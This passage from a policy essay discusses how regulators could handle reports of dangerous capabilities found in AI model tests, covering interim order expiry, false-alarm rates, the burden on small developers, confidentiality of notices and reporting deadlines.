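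A short expiry date would make it harder for a regulator to use a temporary order as an indefinite ban. The Commission's regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures. An order might last 20 business days, long enough for most evaluations, and lapse unless the results justified extending it. However, if testing were slow, the deadline could force the regulator to lift an order on a dangerous model. Allowing one extension when a company obstructs the tests would reduce that risk.

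### Cost, confidentiality and false alarms

If companies had to report every worrying test result, false alarms would be common. Suppose twelve companies each run one light test a month, or 144 a year. Two of the tests detect a real crossing, and 5% of the others give a false alarm. The regulator would receive about nine reports a year, of which seven would be false. If the companies tested every week, it would receive about 33, of which 31 would be false.

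A reasonably staffed office could manage even 33 short notices a year, but 33 orders to stop using a model would be very expensive. A first ambiguous result should therefore lead to a confidential notice, while an order to restrict the model should require stronger evidence or a company's refusal to investigate. Nuclear rules similarly allow different completion times for different problems.

The paperwork would burden a small developer more than a large one. The Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports, and Mehta would tie requirements to a developer's capability and reach. Some allowance for size is sensible, but it should depend mainly on the model, because a small company with a very capable model can be as dangerous as a large one.

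Confidentiality is a harder problem. A notice that an unreleased model can defeat a certain kind of security would interest competitors and attackers. The European Commission already requires its outside experts to protect what they see. When one company is given access to another's unredacted documents, the Commission generally lets only named outside lawyers and experts read them, not the company's own staff. Mehta's reporting form is meant to avoid trade secrets, but his specialist groups would include outside academics and staff on rotation from AI companies. Their expertise would improve the response, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The first notice could go to a few officials and omit the method of attack. Specialists could then study the model on the company's own systems.

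A duty to report bad results might also discourage companies from looking for them. To reduce this risk for incidents, the Code makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a capability notice would need the same protection. The rules would also have to require testing at trigger points that the regulator can challenge, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting by postponing the test.

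The deadline for such a notice should run from the first result that the company cannot explain away, not from the company's final determination. With a limit of five business days, the company in the example would have had to notify the AI Office by 27 November, ten days before the break-in.
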